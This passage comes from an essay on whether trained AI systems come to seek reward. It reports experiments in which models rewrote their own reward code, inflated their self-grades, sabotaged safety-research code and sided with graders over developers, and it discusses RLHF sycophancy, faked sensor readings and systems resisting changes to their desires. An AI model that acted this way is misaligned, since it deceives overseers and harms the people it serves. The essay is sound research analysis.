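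The podcast's hosts suggest interrupting the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent would learn this through another signal, such as a button press. It could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward matches what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too implausible to test, and he would like researchers to find out whether they do.

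### Exploration, planning and priors

Turner's robot could know exactly how its reward reaches it. The dispute is about what an agent does with that knowledge. Cohen's agent treats reward as information about what to pursue, so it changes its plans when it discovers something about the source of reward. Turner's robot would only learn more about how it came to want cans.

| | Turner's robot | Cohen's agent |
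|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Never happens to press the button, or avoids it on purpose | Looks for ways to test where reward comes from |
| Planning | Judges plans by the aims that training has built up | Judges plans by the reward it predicts |
| Priors | Early learning favours concepts about the task | Both models of reward start out plausible |

In the interview, Cohen responds to Turner's view by imagining an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with only a few dozen attempts at each. The agent can't rely on habits from earlier games to know what to do in a new one. To succeed, it must treat something it observes, probably the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with whatever it observes. He also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

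This is a good reply if the system has to learn new goals as it works, as any assistant must if it has to find out what its user wants. But the system could treat its score as evidence about its goal without making the score its goal, as de Font-Reaulx thinks people do with reward signals. So it matters how strongly the system is biased from the start toward treating the score as evidence. Cohen accepts that a strong enough bias would prevent the tampering. He also considers part of the dispute verbal, since he would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win.

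Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. Natural selection is slow and acts only on lives that people have lived, so it has had no time to adapt human desires to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm can use a learned model of the world to generate imaginary situations and reward the system for doing well in them. If some of those situations include a button that sends reward, training could strengthen button-pressing before the system sees a real button. This weakens Turner's argument when applied to systems trained in this way, though designers could leave out situations that include the button.

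### What gets the credit when reward arrives

Turner was writing mainly about systems that learn a policy directly. A model-based learner, which learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan, looks more like Cohen's agent. But Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a model-based learner generally won't try to maximise its reward signal.

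Byrnes divides the learner into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. The planner can't look up the reward that an imagined plan would bring, so it estimates that reward from experience. The editing process corrects the estimates by their errors, much as in the fever example. It has no model of the world and uses rules of thumb, such as changing the appeal of whatever the planner is considering when the reward differs from the estimate.

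The planner might sometimes be thinking about the reward signal itself, which would then get some of the credit. Food, friendship and everything else the planner thought about at other times would get credit too. Byrnes therefore expects what he calls a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal. A strong drive would mean caring only about reward, and he thinks almost no humans have one.

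The signal also arrives at the same time as the surprise, so it gets little of the credit if most of the credit goes to thoughts that come slightly earlier.

A further obstacle is that the editing process acts only on errors. Once a thought predicts a reward accurately, the error is zero, so another thought that predicts the same reward gains no appeal. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers", and psychologists who study conditioning call it blocking. In his example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward, but this doesn't make the child want the signals.

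We can apply this to a parent who learns about dopamine. Suppose that seeing the child happy brings a reward of 10, and that the parent predicts it by adding the appeal of two thoughts, $w_{\text{child}}$ for the child's happiness and $w_{\text{signal}}$ for the signal in the parent's own brain. The error is

$$\delta = 10 - (w_{\text{child}} + w_{\text{signal}})$$

and each thought that is in mind at the time gets an equal share of the correction. From the day the parent reads about dopamine, suppose both thoughts are always present. The final values depend on when that day comes.

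| When the parent learns about dopamine | Final appeal of the child's happiness | Final appeal of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| After the child's happiness already predicts all 10 | 10 | 0 |
| When it predicts 6 of the 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Before any of this learning | 5 | 5 |

The parent in the first row can know everything about dopamine and still want only the child's happiness, because blocking keeps that knowledge from changing what the parent wants. Blocking wouldn't protect a parent who took the drug and got a reward that their thoughts hadn't predicted. The prediction error would be large, and the drug would become appealing, which fits what happens to people who become addicted.

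Byrnes also tentatively suggests that the brain may prefer to credit simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas. For a parent, this would favour the baby's smile over a theory about neurons. For the care system, it could favour the monitor's reading over the child's health, because the reading is a simple input and the child's health is an abstract idea that the system has to infer. If the system learned to value good readings first, blocking would then stop the child's health from gaining any appeal of its own.

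### Shaping desires too much or too little

If the order of learning matters this much, designers might try to stop editing the system's desires once they are right. Byrnes discusses this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The system can still learn facts after that. Finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes someone's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it changes their desires.

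Byrnes warns that if the editing goes on too long, the system's desires will fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. Suppose the monitor sometimes shows a good reading when the child is ill. A care system that values the child's health predicts no reward on those days but receives a reward of 1. The reading gets credit for each surprise, because the child's health can't explain the reward. So blocking no longer protects the child's health wherever the reward signal fails to match it.

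If the editing stops too early, the system may keep an aim that only happened to coincide with the right one. An example in the interview with Cohen is a game in which the agent has to reach a star that is always on the right, so it may learn just to go right. Cohen thinks a capable agent would soon correct this after the star moved, as long as it still received reward. But continued reward also pushes the system toward errors in the reward function, so correcting the aim this way carries that risk.

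Stopping early has two further problems. The first, which Byrnes considers minor, is that the desires the system ends up with depend on accidents of training, so they are hard to predict. The second is that the system has to apply its old concepts to new situations. Suppose a care system learned to value "the child is well" by treating infections, and then has to look after a teenager with a lifelong illness, whose treatment adds years but causes constant pain. People who are unsure about such a case can keep consulting their own reactions to it. Byrnes doubts that a machine without human social instincts could do this, and expects it to make some blatant mistakes. A commenter on his essay objects that present language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases.

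Stopping early also doesn't help if the system learns the wrong concept first. Byrnes suspects that "don't get caught misleading people" is easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately changes how people react.

The system might itself limit the editing. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this sort of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". Turner's robot does the same when it leaves the button alone. But the strategy protects bad aims as well as good ones. Byrnes expects capable systems to resist changes to their desires by default, though he doesn't think this is inevitable. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

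### Experiments with language models

Language models are a hard case for Turner's second premise. Before any training on reward, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which discusses rewards, tests and graders. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he hadn't appreciated this in his original argument. A model can already have thoughts about reward when training on reward begins, and that training might strengthen them. He says the question is still empirical.

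In an early experiment at Anthropic in 2024, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with flattering users' political views. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had never been trained to change. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, while a comparison model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The behaviour was rare, the models are now old, and it is unclear whether the trained model wanted reward or had picked up a general habit of cheating.

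Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models much easier access to the signal. Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

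- the model did the task, and an outside measure of quality set the reward;
- the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward;
- the model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward.

A model in the third arrangement can always earn 1 by giving itself full marks. If the best it can earn honestly is 0.2, full marks earn it 0.8 more each round. Llama quickly learned to do this on the summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the first arrangement. But a model can inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

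Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade the model gave its own work minus its average accuracy. On the summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. They interpret the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from the accuracy measure, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words can score low, and a model that gave it a high grade wouldn't be overconfident. The difference between the two figures is better evidence of the reward's effect, because the model saw the same grading instructions in both cases.

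These results show that training strengthens signal-raising behaviour when that behaviour is available and rewarded, as Turner's first premise predicts. A model that had only learned a habit of writing high grades would produce the same numbers as one that wanted reward.

In work reported in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

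A simple desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage well, because the sabotage earned no reward. The effect of the instructions also suggests that training strengthens more than the rewarded action. A model may be learning to be the sort of system that does such things when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the action, though the claim gives little reason to expect that thinking to be good.

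### Following the grader or the developer

The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The study defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

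Researchers tested for this by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They didn't state the preferences in the instructions because a model might disbelieve them, or recognise a test and choose the answer that would look good.

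They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
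| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, it mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring a finished task.

A similar trend appeared in a more neutral test of programming style, in which the grader might prefer one way of writing a loop and users another. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other parties, neither of them a grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later models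 seem to have become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more likely to act on anything they had read.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is strong evidence that training on reward can make what a grader wants matter more to a model than what its developers want. It counts against any version of Turner's argument in which thoughts about reward stay marginal in language models. It doesn't support all of Cohen's argument, because the models got their beliefs from documents, not from experiments to find out where their reward came from. The results also come from versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as varying with the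 situation. A model might think about graders while programming and about the user in ordinary conversation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly interested in how a scorer worked.

### Telling the task, the approval and the reward apart

A model that follows its grader might want the grader's approval, or it might want the reward signal that normally comes with approval. Højmark and colleagues' experiment distinguishes both from wanting to do the task as the developers intended, which is the first distinction a developer needs. They don't try to separate wanting approval from wanting the reward signal. The next table shows how we would expect a system to behave if it had only one of the three aims.

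| Situation | Wants to do the task as intended | Wants the grader's approval | Wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards exactly what the developers intend | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| The grader rewards something else | Follows the developers | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
| The grader will judge the work, but no reward will follow | Does the task | Follows the grader | Has no reason to please the grader |
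| The system can set its own reward, and the grader would disapprove | Leaves the reward alone | Leaves the reward alone | Sets the reward |
| No grader will see the work, and no reward will follow | Does the task | Has no reason to do the task | Has no reason to do the task |

Ordinary good performance, however consistent, belongs in the first row and fits all three aims. The experiment on o3 belongs in the second row. The 2024 Anthropic experiment comes closest to the fourth row, but the model had no clear information about what a grader would think of its rewriting the code. The grade inflation that Africa and Ting found doesn't separate approval from reward, because the model's own grade served as both.

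The third row would be the most useful to test next. Researchers could use the same method of invented documents to convince one copy of a model that a grader's scores feed into its training, and another copy that nobody will use them. If both copies followed the grader equally, the model would seem to want approval or to be acting from habit. If only the first copy did, the model would seem to care about the reward or its effects.

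That last possibility matters because a system can also seek reward as a means. A model that wanted something else might please its grader so that training wouldn't change it, and it would behave like a reward-seeker in the first three rows. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both kinds. To tell them apart, researchers could convince a model that earning high reward on a task would lead to training that replaced its other aims. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would still try to earn it, while one protecting another aim would have a reason to do badly.

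## What a machine that serves human values should aim at

Even if engineers could train a machine to pursue exactly what they chose rather than its own reward, they would still have to choose what it should pursue. A machine meant to serve a parent should presumably pursue what the parent values. But a parent helping a sick child may value the good feeling, the belief that the child is well, their own part in helping, and the child's welfare.

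### Four targets for one parent

A hypothetical household machine has four plans to choose from. It can treat the child itself. It can show the parent how to give the treatment, which works a little less often because the parent sometimes misses a dose. It can forge a report that the child has recovered, or it can slip the parent the drug. The table gives each plan invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Parent's feeling | Parent's belief that the child is well | Parent's own act of helping | Child's welfare |
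|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the child | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Show the parent how to do it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Forge a report | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Drug the parent | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each column has a different best option. A machine that aims at the parent's feeling uses the drug. One that aims at the parent's belief forges the report and has to keep the parent away from the child's bedside. One that aims at the parent's act of helping hands over the medicine, but it has no reason to end the illness, and it would do even better with a treatment the parent had to repeat every day for years. Only the machine that aims at the child's welfare picks the most effective treatment.

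The parent may still want more than the child's welfare. Many people in the giving experiments seemed to care about their own part as well as the outcome. A machine that aimed only at the child's welfare would shut the parent out for a small gain in effectiveness, and would lie to an anxious parent if a calm parent made a better nurse.

Averaging the columns to cover everything can also go wrong. If the parent's feeling and the child's welfare count equally, treating the child scores 0.8. Treating the child and drugging the parent scores 0.95, so the machine does both, whether or not the parent would have agreed.

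### Human reward functions as a target

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin assessed a target that underlies all four. He starts from the proposal that AI systems should learn what individual people value, and points out that people can value things by choosing them, desiring them, judging them to be good, or responding to them as rewards. A person's reward function, in his sense, is their innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable when learning what else to value. A normal reward function assigns positive values to food and some kinds of social contact, and a negative value to injury.

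Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person living it. He applies this test using a list of goods that philosophers have proposed, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He also suggests being wary of any target that would give a high score to life in Nozick's experience machine.

At first, people's reward functions seem a fairly good target for a machine that serves human values. They are fundamental, because people learn their other values from them. A life with a lot of reward would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would include real relationships if only those brought high social reward. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing, but some psychologists and computer scientists think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward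 life would include at least some of both.

Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. If the reward signal reaches the learning agent from another part of the brain, as Barto holds, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. If pleasure counts as reward, a very pleasant life in the experience machine would also be high in reward. And people may not have a single reward function, since the brain seems to use several learning systems that might have different ones.

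The case for optimism assumes that only real relationships bring high social reward. But an innate response to a smile is unlikely to depend on whether the smile is sincere, so a good imitation of the child might bring the parent as much reward as the child does. Butlin also lists specific friendships among the things people must learn to value. A parent's love for this child is presumably learned in the same way, and a machine that served only the parent's innate reward function would have no reason to prefer this child to another who smiled more.

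His test also has a gap, at least for parents. A target passes if the parent's life would be good for the parent, so it could pass while the child stayed ill, unless the child's health is part of what makes the parent's life go well.

### Caring about things that nobody observes

Suppose the designer decides on the child's welfare, as the parent understands it. In John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on an AI research forum, the difficulty is to say what this target is. People care about latent variables, such as a child's health, and not just about their own estimates of them. If $X$ is the child's true state and $o$ is what the parent has observed, the parent values $u(X)$ but can calculate only the estimate

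$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid o].$$

A machine that maximises this estimate can do so by changing $o$, as the forged report does. The parent wanted it to raise $u(X)$.

In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one world, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures of another world include news coverage of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

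More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Suppose the AI shows a person pictures of 100 worlds, 20 of which contain an atrocity, but the pictures show it in only five. The person ranks those five low. The rule "avoid atrocities" wrongly predicts a low ranking for the other 15, while the rule "avoid atrocities that appear in the pictures" gets all 100 right. An AI that treats the rankings as accurate will become more confident in the wrong rule with every ranking it collects.

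The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people can't work out all the consequences of an action, and their picture of the world may be wrong. Some actions may involve concepts they lack, as genetic engineering would have for a premodern farmer. Watching what people do also has limits. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, but his choices can't reveal this if they never affect those people.

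$X$ is a variable in the human's model, so if the machine tries to maximise $u(X)$ in its own, better model of the world, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to $X$. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person doesn't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy, but there are no ghosts for the machine to help. The machine will make bad predictions if it adopts the person's model, but the person's values may be undefined if it doesn't.

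Most of what parents care about is easier to identify than ghosts. Wentworth thinks that some latent variables, such as trees, correspond to real patterns. Even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. A child's health is a similar pattern, since knowing that a child has pneumonia helps predict the child's breathing, temperature and energy next week. It is harder to say whether "flourishing" or "having a good childhood" corresponds to one pattern, several or none.

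Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that researchers shouldn't impose a translation between the two models from outside. People often discover that something they value doesn't exist as they had imagined it, and they revise their concepts in ways they endorse on reflection. He thinks an AI should learn those ways and follow them. He also doubts that people should want an AI to substitute its beliefs for theirs. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese, it could make plans that nobody trusted, even if it had people's values exactly right. If people did have good reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that started from their standards of evidence would come to trust it too.

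A medieval parent who believes that illness is an imbalance of the four humours might ask a machine to restore the balance in a feverish child. The machine could bleed the child, as the parent's theory recommends. It could report that humours don't exist and do nothing. Or it could treat the infection. On Demski's view, the machine should work out how the parent would revise the request after learning about infections through a process the parent considers fair. Most parents would surely say they had wanted the child to get better, and that the humours were only a theory of how to do that.

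This seems right for the fever, because the parent already has a purpose that doesn't depend on the theory. In the ghost case, it is less clear what purpose remains. One descendant might decide to honour the memory of the dead, another might look after the living, and a third might conclude that the concern was a mistake. How people revise a concept can also depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. A machine that presents the evidence therefore has some control over the values it is trying to learn, and Demski's proposal needs a way to tell teaching from manipulation.

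### When a machine learns a means as an end

A machine could find the right variables and still misread how the parent values them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. One reason to doubt this assumption is that a choice combines what someone likes with what they expect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

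In the terms of reinforcement learning, if Alice dislikes vegetables and the assistant cooks more of them, it has mistaken their high value for high reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the two when, after shifting and rescaling,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is what the person wants for its own sake, $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. One might expect this to be harmless or even useful, since a machine rewarded for taking the steps that a person values should take those steps. Marklund and colleagues prove that it can be disastrous, using an example with only three states.

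Their example fits a child with a recurring illness. While the child is on a waiting list, each day counts as 0 and brings a 1% chance that a treatment place will open. Treatment hurts, so each day of it counts as −1. A machine runs the treatment and can either finish it after a day or prolong it indefinitely. If the machine finishes it, the child recovers the next day, which counts as 20, then falls ill again and rejoins the list. The aim is the highest average score per day.

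If the machine always finishes the treatment, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and brings 19 points, or about 0.19 a day. Being in treatment saves 100 days of waiting, so its value is about 18.6 points (100 × 0.186) higher than that of being on the list. The value of recovery is 19.8 points higher than that of being on the list. If the machine learns a reward that is 90% true reward and 10% value, the reward for a day of treatment rises from −1 to about +0.96, while the rewards for waiting and recovery hardly change.

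| Policy | True average per day | Average per day by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each treatment | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Prolong the treatment forever | −1 | 0.96 |
| Never start treatment | 0 | 0 |

The machine keeps the child in painful treatment forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward. With these numbers, a conflation of a little over 6% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the same result if the recovery is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

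The usual way of learning rewards from people can produce this error. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what will happen next. Suppose one clip ends with the child going into treatment and the other with the child still on the list. The parent picks treatment because recovery will follow. The algorithm then infers that treatment is in itself 18.6 points better than waiting, when it is 1 point worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people take later outcomes into account like this, and every comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward will be the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

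Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high when the agent was about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Real therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A machine that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake might repeat it forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

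The danger arises only in environments where the state that people really want is hard to revisit, and where a step on the way to it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. The proofs cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards won't be an exact blend of reward and value. They also note that some related errors are less harmful. For example, the best policy doesn't change if a machine learns how much worse each action is than the best available one and treats this as the reward. But in experiments by Knox and colleagues, agents did poorly when they had learned this quantity only approximately.

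Much of what parents do for children is a means to something else. They arrange injections, enforce bedtimes and insist on homework. A machine that learned from these choices alone might conclude that parents value injections for their own sake. It could also mistake the parent's act of helping for an end, because parents usually give the medicine themselves. To test whether helping is an end, the machine could offer to give the medicine and see whether the parent minded, much as economists vary what other donors give.

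### What approval rewards in practice

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. The people judging usually see the answers but not their consequences, so their approval depends on what they believe after reading them, just as the parent's relief depends on believing the hospital report.

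Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this teaches a model to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ now stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose a parent writes that a spreading rash is surely nothing, and the untrained model agrees in 30% of its answers. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the parent, the model will agree 54% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 76% when it is 2. If agreeing earns one point less, the rate falls to about 5% when $\beta$ is 2.

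So it matters which answers real reward models score higher. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Training on approval therefore favours a comfortable belief over the truth on a large minority of these questions.

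The people comparing answers might prefer agreement with the user because it seems kinder. They might also share the user's mistake and pick the answer they believe is true. In that case, asking them to be stricter about accuracy wouldn't help. An earlier analysis that Shapira and colleagues cite found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

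*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured satisfaction and outcomes separately. The researchers trained small language models to advise simulated customers choosing among three products that only the adviser could examine. A customer who bought something unsuitable scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. When customers rated the advice right after the conversation, training steadily raised their ratings while their real outcomes fell below zero. One model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the sets had 8K resolution, when none did. When customers rated the advice after learning how their purchase had turned out, training improved both satisfaction and outcomes.

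This is good evidence that the timing of approval matters, although another language model played the customers during training. Waiting helps only if the person approving eventually learns the outcome. A customer finds out what a television can do, but the parent who never discovers that a report was forged will still approve of it years later.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for risks of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the model endorsed, and most of these users kept believing the theories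 rather than expressing regret.

The ratings don't show that users liked the distortion itself. They might have liked the sympathy that came with it, or, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, they might want to defer to somebody. Either way, a company that trained on the ratings would reinforce these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier response. Companies now train on written principles as well as human feedback, which may reduce the problem, but it has reached products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

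### If the child's welfare is partly a feeling

A child who is doing well usually feels good, and on some theories, well-being consists only of feeling good. The choice between the parent's feeling and the child's welfare can then seem to be only a choice between two people's feelings. A machine that is not allowed to drug the parent to produce good feelings could then seem to have no reason not to drug the child instead.

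The distinction between the two targets still holds, because the child's happiness is a latent variable for the parent, just as the child's blood pressure is. To illustrate caring about the world and not just his estimate of it, Wentworth says he wants other people to be happy, not merely to look happy to him. A forged report about the child's happiness would fail this parent just as a forged report about an infection would. It matters whether the machine changes what the parent cares about, which can be someone else's feeling, or only the parent's evidence for it.

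But the worry about drugging the child is real. If the child's welfare consists only of pleasant feelings, a machine that aims at it has the same reason to stimulate the child's brain as a machine that aims at the parent's feeling has to stimulate the parent's. Most parents would be appalled, as Nozick expected when he imagined a child living happily among false friends. So parents seem to want more for their children than pleasure, though a parent who thought only pleasure mattered would have no grounds to object.

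Butlin mentions two alternatives to the view that only pleasure is good for a person. If the child's welfare consists of goods such as friendship and knowledge, the machine has to bring those about, which a drug can't do. If it consists of the child getting what they want, the machine has to learn the child's values. It then has to decide again whether to aim at the child's feelings, the child's beliefs or the facts.

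The child may also want the parent to be happy, which creates a regress because each one's welfare then depends on the other's. Let the parent's welfare be $a + k w_c$ and the child's be $b + k w_p$, where $w_p$ and $w_c$ are the two totals, $a$ and $b$ are how well each person's life goes apart from the other's, and $k$ is how much each cares about the other. If $a$ is 4, $b$ is 6 and $k$ is 0.5, the only solution is about 9.3 for the parent and 10.7 for the child. If each cares only about the other's welfare, so that $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $k$ is 1, any two equal totals are a solution, and the machine has nothing to improve. The regress is harmless as long as someone in the family wants something besides the others' welfare, such as to be out of pain.

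## Ways to write a reward that refers to the outcome

After a designer decides that the care system should serve the child's welfare, someone has to write code that computes its reward using only instrument readings. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. We can see where each one fails by imagining it in a system that plans very well and can alter the child's monitor.

### Rewarding measured results

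The simplest option is to measure the result and reward that. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, recommend this for AI systems in general. They object to the common practice of having an expert grade a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, because a system trained this way can't discover a treatment that works better than the expert expects. They would instead use "grounded rewards", which come from the environment after the system has acted. For a health assistant, these might be the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as how much a headache hurts after taking medicine.

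For the care system, the designer might convert three readings into scores between 0 and 1 and write

$$R = 0.5\,(\text{temperature}) + 0.3\,(\text{oxygen}) + 0.2\,(\text{sleep}).$$

A monitor has an advantage over approval because it responds to what happened to the child, not to how sensible the plan sounded. Similarly, simulated shoppers got better advice when they rated it after learning how their purchases had turned out.

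Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a system can raise a measurement without bringing about the outcome. A system rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's hours of sleep can drug the user. A care system could clip the oxygen sensor to a healthy sibling's finger and sedate the sick child.

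Changing the weights doesn't help. Suppose treatment would bring scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.83, while faking all three readings would bring 1. Whatever positive weights the designer chooses, as long as they add up to 1, treatment can't earn more than 0.9 and faking still earns 1. A more complicated formula has the same problem. If the system can make the instruments show any numbers, it can pick the ones the formula scores highest, so treatment can at best earn the same reward as faking.

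Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network, rather than a fixed formula, to select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would gradually adjust the network. If a factory system started making so many paperclips that people became worried, their concern would change its reward before it did much damage. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when they see someone gaming those targets, and they admit that the approach can't guarantee perfect alignment.

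Byrnes calls the set of formulas such a network could choose from a "snake pit" because he thinks every one of them would lead a powerful system to behave dangerously, so a clever way of choosing among them would not help. He also points out that the user's satisfaction is one more measurement, which the system could raise by threatening the user. His account of the proposal is partly a guess, since Silver and Sutton describe it in only a few paragraphs.

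The dispute is largely about whether people will notice the problem in time. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's systems by watching for bad behaviour, switching the system off and changing the reward. He expects this approach to stop working once a system can foresee human intervention and plan around it. In the hospital it could fail sooner, because a parent who believes a forged reading has no reason to complain.

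Byrnes considers limiting the reward to the near future. A care system rewarded only for the next hour has little reason to spend a week outwitting the technicians, but it also has little reason to start a ten-day course of antibiotics. Long-term planning is much of what Silver and Sutton want from these systems.

Byrnes's examples concern a system that pursues whatever the reward function scores highly. Training might instead leave a system with other aims, and this error could in principle cancel the errors in the reward function. Byrnes thinks this unlikely, and a designer can't count on it. A reward based on measurements therefore needs either instruments whose readings are harder to fake than the result is to produce, or people who will discover the fakery soon enough to change the reward function.

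### Treating reward as evidence

A designer can also keep the reward signal but have the system treat it as evidence of what people want, much as the brain does, according to evidentialism.

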